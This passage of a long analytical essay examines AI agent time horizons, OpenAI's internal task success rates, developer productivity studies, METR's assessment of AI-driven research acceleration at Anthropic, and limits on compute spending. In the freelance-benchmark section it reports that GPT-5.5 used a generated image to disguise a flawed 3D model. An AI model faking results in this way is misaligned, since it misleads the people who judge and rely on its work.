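This ranking only partly fits the idea that AI does best where a computer can check the result. Engineers can test serving code and time how fast it runs, yet it ranks last, well below communication, which is much harder to score. The table doesn't adjust for task length, so agents may do badly on serving code partly because those tasks are longer. Agents also don't need to be right about everything to be useful at monitoring, where much of the work is noticing that something has gone wrong.

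OpenAI can't judge all these tasks by running a fixed set of tests. For its September report, it used an AI agent to look for evidence and classify whether each task had succeeded. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would have needed, since nobody had timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 20 of every 100 tasks are uncertain and 46% of the others succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded.

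The September and November reports also count success differently, so joining them into one trend would be misleading. In the September data, researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its method between the two reports.

The rise from 23% to 46% in the November report may partly reflect researchers becoming better at choosing what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) points out. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were also handing over more high-level work. If the tasks within each length group became harder as a result, the success rates understate the improvement in ability.

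### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam gets much less impressive results from the same kind of data. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. By his estimate, the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that the gap grew between June and October, but only in OpenAI's data, because Google published figures for just one period.

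An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. METR's formula relates success rate to task length, and two success rates are enough to determine its two unknowns. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's November figures, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
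| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Success rates on long tasks more than doubled, but the 80% horizon barely moved because the fitted curve became shallower, with β falling from 1.0 to 0.66. On this fit, success on a 15-minute task rose only from 77% to 81%. Marcus's complaint that a 50% threshold hides unreliability therefore applies more strongly to the results from inside OpenAI than to METR's own chart, where the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the longer record.

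The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and the fit extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. If October's 35% had been 32%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and if it had been 38%, under 7 minutes. The doubling time of 19 months is just as sensitive to small changes in the data. The same changes would move the 50% horizon by only about 10%, since it lies close to the length of the tasks that OpenAI reported on.

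### Does the gap survive the adjustments?

Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for errors in the agents' tools. This makes the comparison fairer, because METR designs its tasks to have a clear goal and a solution, whereas real requests often have neither. Lee observes that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

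Horizons at high success thresholds are very sensitive to such failures. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at all the rest to reach 80%. Assuming this in the October fit raises the 80% horizon for the remaining requests from 16 minutes to about 44. Benchmark extrapolation gives roughly nine hours, which is still about twelve times as long, even with this generous allowance. Naam is therefore right that the adjustment doesn't change his main conclusion.

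The benchmark side of his comparison is less solid. The nine hours are an estimate from the rule of thumb that converts points on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons, and that rule was based on weaker models than the ones it is applied to here. Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, had a measured 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

The comparison also depends on whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam himself reports that METR understood this problem and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such an expert, a "16-minute" task there could take more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, which is less than two doublings, or about seven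 months of progress at the benchmark pace.

Tenfold is the top of the range, and nobody has timed the same people on both kinds of work. If the factor were three, an elevenfold gap would remain. But this is the best reply to Naam in METR's published work, and METR made the point before he wrote. The *AI 2027* forecasters had also warned that benchmark times and real working times might differ greatly.

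A difference in yardsticks would multiply every month's figure by the same number, so it can't explain a gap that keeps growing. How fast the gap grows depends mostly on the choice of threshold. Benchmark horizons have been doubling about every four months. The fit gives a doubling time of five months for OpenAI's 50% horizon and 19 months for its 80% horizon. The gap would grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year at the 50% threshold, but fivefold at the 80% threshold. Naam's data also cover only a short period, June to October, which includes the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI restricted the environments in which researchers could run its newest models.

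In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the chart's influence, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. For instance, few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Launching a training run often involves both, since a wrong setting can waste a lot of expensive computing time, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at it only 35% of the time. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because the benchmark results and the real success rates rose in the same months. The benchmark showed the right direction, even though it exaggerated the level.

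A low 80% horizon is also weak evidence about whether an agent saves time. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task and spends 15 minutes writing the request and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher saves more than an hour on average, even though most attempts fail. This saving depends on the researcher recognising failures quickly. TechRadar reports that work that looked complete sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, and OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.

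### Freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's.

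When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs at pro*. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed 4.2%, although METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Taken literally, that horizon would have meant completing about half of the projects.

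Most of these projects are not software work, so the index does not directly test METR's chart. It does show that scores can be very low and still grow very fast. The top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, doubling about every three months, which is at least as fast as METR's horizons grew. However, much of the rise comes from one model, Fable 5, which scored almost twice as high as the next best, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but its score would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

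The project also tested AI models as judges, and they were far too generous. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and judges could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. OpenAI's classifier is also an AI judge. Its job is easier when a log records whether a training run started, but if it is even slightly too lenient, the true success rates are lower than 46% and 35%.

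### Are developers faster?

Success rates leave out the time people spend on instructions, corrections and review, so the most direct test is to time developers with and without AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, another summary of METR's work, reports the best-known result, which is that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the tasks they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

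The study covered developers who knew their own code deeply and so had the least to gain from help, and the AI models they used are now old. METR began a larger follow-up and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

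METR does not trust the new estimates, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work as planned. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. This probably excluded the cases in which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. The effect has changed from a slowdown in early 2025 to a speed-up, but its size is still unknown.

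The developers' mistaken belief in 2025 is a reason to be careful with surveys. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a larger survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. These answers are good evidence that researchers value the agents, but weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes, which also depends on computing power and the ideas people pursue.

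### More code than finished software

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of the job. If it originally took a little over a third of developers' time, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while planning, testing, review and other work took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. AI may also produce more code for the same result. Downloads might lag because users have no more time to try new software than they did before.

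Checking is among the slowest steps to speed up, and more output requires more of it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after publishing them because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power.

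### Heavy users and everyone else

People also differ very widely in how much they use AI, and averages of its effect on work don't show this. OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents by what the same use would cost a customer at list prices.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
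| Ratio | about 12 | about 7 | about 10 |

OpenAI says its heaviest users are pulling further ahead. Their lead has grown in dollars, and since September in relative terms too, but the ratio was at least as high in August, so three months of data don't establish a lasting trend towards inequality. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth had at least 16. Running time can include hours when an agent is stuck, so it measures activity rather than useful work.

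Few other employers could copy this. A customer paying $2,400 a day per researcher would spend $600,000 on each one over a year of 250 working days, several times the salary of most programmers. OpenAI presumably pays less because it runs the models itself, and its researchers also get models before anyone else.

Outside the AI industry, AI use is spreading far more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled in that time. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both discussed the survey in August 2026.

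The two figures measure different things. The survey counts a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that runs hundreds of agents, so use within firms can grow much faster than the number of firms that use AI. But almost four in five American firms reported not using AI, so even an agent that worked as well in an office as on a benchmark would not yet have changed anything at those firms.

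## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use their own models to do research, so a better model can speed up the work that produces the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the effect is strong enough, while a weaker effect makes research faster without repeatedly raising the pace. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026.

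### A model of the loop

Let A stand for AI capability, on a scale such as the time horizon, where steady progress means steady doublings. When A doubles, the AI helps researchers more, and the company's effective research effort rises by a factor of 2^a. The next improvement is also harder to find, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Suppose that the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises by a factor of 2^d. The growth rate is then effort divided by difficulty:

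growth rate = c·A^a/A^d = c·A^(a − d)

The constant c covers everything else the company puts in, such as people and chips. Growth accelerates only if

a > d

and each doubling takes 2^(d − a) times as long as the one before. In the table, d is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. The strong loop has an a of 0.8 and the weak loop an a of 0.4.

| Doubling | Strong loop | Weak loop |
|---|---|---|
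| 1st | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2nd | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |
| 3rd | 3.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 5th | 2.3 months | 7.0 months |
| 8th | 1.5 months | 10.6 months |

In the strong loop, growth is hyperbolic and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 31 months, although no real process could follow it that far. In the weak loop, growth slows even though AI contributes more to the research every year.

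Companies also keep adding people and chips. If c grows at a steady rate n, growth in the weak loop settles at n/(d − a) instead of fading, compared with n/d without any help from AI. With the numbers in the table, AI would eventually triple the pace of progress, but growth would still be exponential, and it would slow if the company stopped adding people and chips. A large speed-up from AI therefore does not prove that the loop can sustain itself.

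Researchers at METR were working on this distinction before they saw Anthropic's data. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a July 2026 piece in METR's *Notes* about a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. The paper models how AI may accelerate AI research, and separately examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

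A small METR team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute (the computing power used for training), staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

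The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

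The finding surprised METR. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text published by uncutnews.ch, explains that because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up compute, a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. In the model above, d is large, so something must have greatly increased research effort.

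METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. The AI mostly assists people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

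### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's two estimates together imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1, and the 20% of that increase not due to AI is 0.18. Without AI's contribution, the pace would have been 1.18, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of METR's overall range.

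| Overall speed-up | Pace without AI's contribution | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The last column measures the gain over whatever help AI already gave before October 2025, not over research without any AI.

In the model, AI multiplies the pace by d/(d − a) in the long run. If 1.6 were the full effect, a would be about 38% of d, and the loop would have to become more than two and a half times as strong before it could sustain itself. This is only a rough guide. The pace takes time to settle, so today's figure may understate the long-run effect, and a probably rises as AI moves from helping with code to running whole experiments.

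The 80% figure is METR's subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa reports that one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Another candidate is the compute that Anthropic spends on experiments, which is separate from the compute in its final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published three weeks after METR's report, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

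software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. If AI makes them K times as productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute for experiments. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI directly contributes 55% of that speedup and the extra compute contributes 45%. By this calculation, AI's direct contribution is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration.

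An account from one of METR's interviews fits this picture. People at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI they try far more of them, and each experiment needs compute. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, since the company has redacted much of the information about what it did. If chips were scarce or expensive, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI's direct share would be larger.

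The figures of 80% and 44% partly measure different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have lost the productivity gain and much of its reason to expand its experiments. If it had kept the AI but held compute for experiments at its old trend, it would have lost only the benefit of that expansion. METR's figure is closer to the right one for judging how much AI matters today, while Tadepalli's is more useful for estimating what would happen if the supply of chips stopped keeping up. In the strong loop above, a is 0.8. If compute for experiments could not grow at all, a would fall to 0.55 × 0.8, or 0.44, which is below the 0.6 needed, so the loop would fade even with the same AI.

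The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader version of the argument. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's result is consistent with this, because it ruled out only one input, training compute. The economists' result also leaves room for a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for chips and staff. That loop is slower than one in which AI improves AI directly, and it depends on how long money and compute can keep growing.

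### How firm the 1.9 is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its own effect would be a factor of only 1.3.

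The estimated speed-up also depends on the date chosen as the end of the old pace. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online digest of Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the ratio of the new slope to the old for three possible dates.

| Slope changes at | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 points a year | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
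| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The last ratio depends on very few models, so it deserves little weight. The date METR uses, October 2025, is close to the other two, so its result does not depend on an unusual choice of date. According to the digest, most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score uncertain.

Unreleased models add to the evidence but are harder to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The technical report for the released model Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Those models supply the data for the most recent months, which strongly influence the new slope.

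METR's warning about a slow baseline would matter if Anthropic had first fallen behind its rivals and then caught up. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration was this kind of catching up. The digest's figures give this only limited support, since the pace before the change, about 15 points a year, was close to the 14 that Epoch AI found for record-setting reasoning models. But Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's may not be exactly comparable.

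A better reason for doubt is that the best publicly available models have improved at 14 to 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024, with no sign of a doubling. A company improving at 29 points a year would gain about 15 points in a year on a frontier improving at 14. Either Anthropic began well behind, or its unreleased models are now well ahead of anything the public can use, or its own index exaggerates the gain. Independent scores for those models would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, METR's result is evidence of acceleration at one company, but much weaker evidence of acceleration across the frontier as a whole.

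The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. If AI helps most in training models for such tasks, the AECI will rise faster than the models' usefulness in open-ended research. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had increased further just before the assessment ended and growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real effects.

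### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the redacted material includes estimates of acceleration in training, a breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks.

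The last of these matters most for the feedback model, because a bottleneck would show up as a rising d. METR found no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but readers can't judge how close any of the limits are. METR's view of the bottlenecks also changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its finding.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold such evidence while warning that AI may soon double the pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published far more detail about its own research. Zvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be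 right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its internal figures. In August, its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

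The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A fixed threshold is hard to apply to a quantity that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, because a company can honestly report being on either side.

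### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. In September it reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the result.

A rising share of work led by Claude is good evidence that people are handing over larger pieces of research, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The share also leaves out AI's help with work that people lead, and a model could lead a quarter of the work without improving the part that limits progress.

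Anthropic's figures for code are larger and harder to interpret. The company said in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a note that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

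Other tests measure narrower skills. Anthropic has each new model try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The speedup therefore doubled about four times in eleven months. But the test has a clear target that a computer can time, and Anthropic's real training code probably has much less room for improvement because expert engineers have already worked on it for years. On the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. These tasks are closer to research work, but they still measure coding.

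The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. In October, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, if a 12-fold gain applied to all research labour and compute for experiments stayed the same, software progress would be 12^0.55, or almost four, times as fast. The measured factor of 1.6 would require researchers to be only about 2.4 times as productive.

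That second figure assumes all progress comes from better software. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from larger training runs, whose growth did not speed up, software must have accelerated more to produce the same total. The required productivity gain then rises to about 3.7, still less than a third of what employees reported.

METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The report used the survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Neither that survey nor the October polls, which support an alarming conclusion, is strong evidence.

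In April, Greenblatt proposed a more demanding definition of a productivity gain in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having no AI but technical staff who could each do four hours of work in an hour. That work includes meetings, planning and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached that level. METR's result suggests that he was right about the fourfold figure in April, even though his forecast for the year's speed-up in research now looks too low.

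### What forecasters changed in November

METR's report led many forecasters to expect faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project went back to forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027, the date in his original scenario. Zvi changed his forecast only slightly, because he had already expected an acceleration of this size. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

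Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on research automation. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. In February, before any of these data existed, Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to predict 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls between these two predictions, but it is a goal rather than a forecast, and all three define automation differently.

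Extrapolating the share of research that Claude leads gives a false sense of precision. A straight line through only the first and last data points, with "under 1%" treated as 1%, reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by the end of January 2027. The straight line assumes that each further piece of research is as easy to hand over as the last, while the S-curve assumes that the final 10% goes much more slowly than the middle. Neither allows for a kind of work, such as choosing research directions, at which AI might stay weak for years.

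OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often on some kinds of real research tasks than on others, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. METR's report is a good reason to expect more help from AI than most forecasters did a year ago. It is much weaker evidence about when research will be fully automated, because AI assistance can double the pace of research while people still do the work that limits its speed.

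Repeating the assessment could show whether the loop is getting stronger. In the feedback model, progress settles at a constant pace if the loop is weak and inputs grow steadily, but keeps accelerating if the loop is strong. If Anthropic's pace in October 2027 were still about twice the old one, the report would have recorded a single large gain from AI assistance. If it were four times the old pace, without a matching increase in staff or compute for experiments, there would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

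## How long compute, money and power can keep growing

Even a weak feedback loop can support exponential growth as long as AI companies keep adding people and chips. According to the resource argument for a bounded curve, companies can't keep adding both at the present rate for many more years. This argument starts from the resources that progress requires, so it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to past scores.

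### Why steady progress needs multiplying inputs

Suppose that capability, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises by a fixed step s each time effective compute grows tenfold. Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it:

capability = a + s·log₁₀(compute × efficiency)

If compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of e, then

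points gained per year = s·(log₁₀ g + log₁₀ e)

The yearly gain stays constant only while g and e stay constant. If compute started at one unit and grew by one unit every year, it would contribute 0.30 of a step in the first year and 0.04 in the tenth. Capability has no ceiling in this model, so it would keep rising, but more slowly each year, which on a chart looks much like the approach to a plateau.

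### What companies use and spend now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together give 5.2-fold growth, close to the figure for compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending more money and the rest from better chips.

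The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which tallies capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The H100, an Nvidia chip, serves as a unit of computing capacity.

| Input | Latest level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for frontier training runs | 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the largest known run (Grok 4) | 5-fold |
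| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | – | 2.5-fold |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 3.3-fold |
| Capital spending of the four companies | over $210 billion in the third quarter | 1.8-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's data-centre power | 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | 3-fold |

These rates can't all continue, because training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. That is possible only while the leading companies take a larger share of the world's computing power every year. The supply of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though not statistically significant ones.

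Physical limits are already delaying some plans. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so some of the limits on 2028 are already visible. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Another company could still open a larger site by that date, or train a model across several sites.

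Memory is another constraint. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that memory and advanced packaging, rather than processors, held back chip production in 2025. It also describes electricity as less of a bottleneck in the United States than people think, although the power needed for the largest training runs more than doubles every year.

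### How many years a budget allows

If spending grows by a factor of g each year, the time until it reaches a given budget is

years left = ln(budget/current spending)/ln g

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest technology companies had been raising their spending by about 70% a year. The middle column of the table assumes this growth rate continues.

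| Most the world will spend on AI per year | Years left at 70% growth | Years left at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 5% of world output | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% of world output | 4.3 | 2.3 |

At the slower rate, doubling the maximum budget allows only 16 more months of growth. People can therefore disagree widely about that maximum and still agree that growth must slow by the early 2030s, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

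The last column shows the case where the leading companies already use most of the world's AI chips. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry's compute would have to grow fourfold too. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so they reach about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, they reach 80% in three years.

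Financial analysts expect spending to slow much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly flat until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been far too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, The Next Web (2026) reports.

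Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because companies keep their old chips and new ones provide more computing power per dollar. If the world's stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then levels off, the stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

### Who pays

The capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds the cash from their operations, so the money no longer comes only from profits. In June, Epoch AI projected that this would happen around the third quarter of 2026, because spending was growing 70% a year and cash only 23%. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* puts their latest quarterly spending at $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. If both growth rates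 held for another year, the gap would grow to almost $150 billion a quarter.

Investors are uneasy about AI spending. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. But Fitzgerald quotes Amazon and Google as planning to spend significantly more in 2027, and Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

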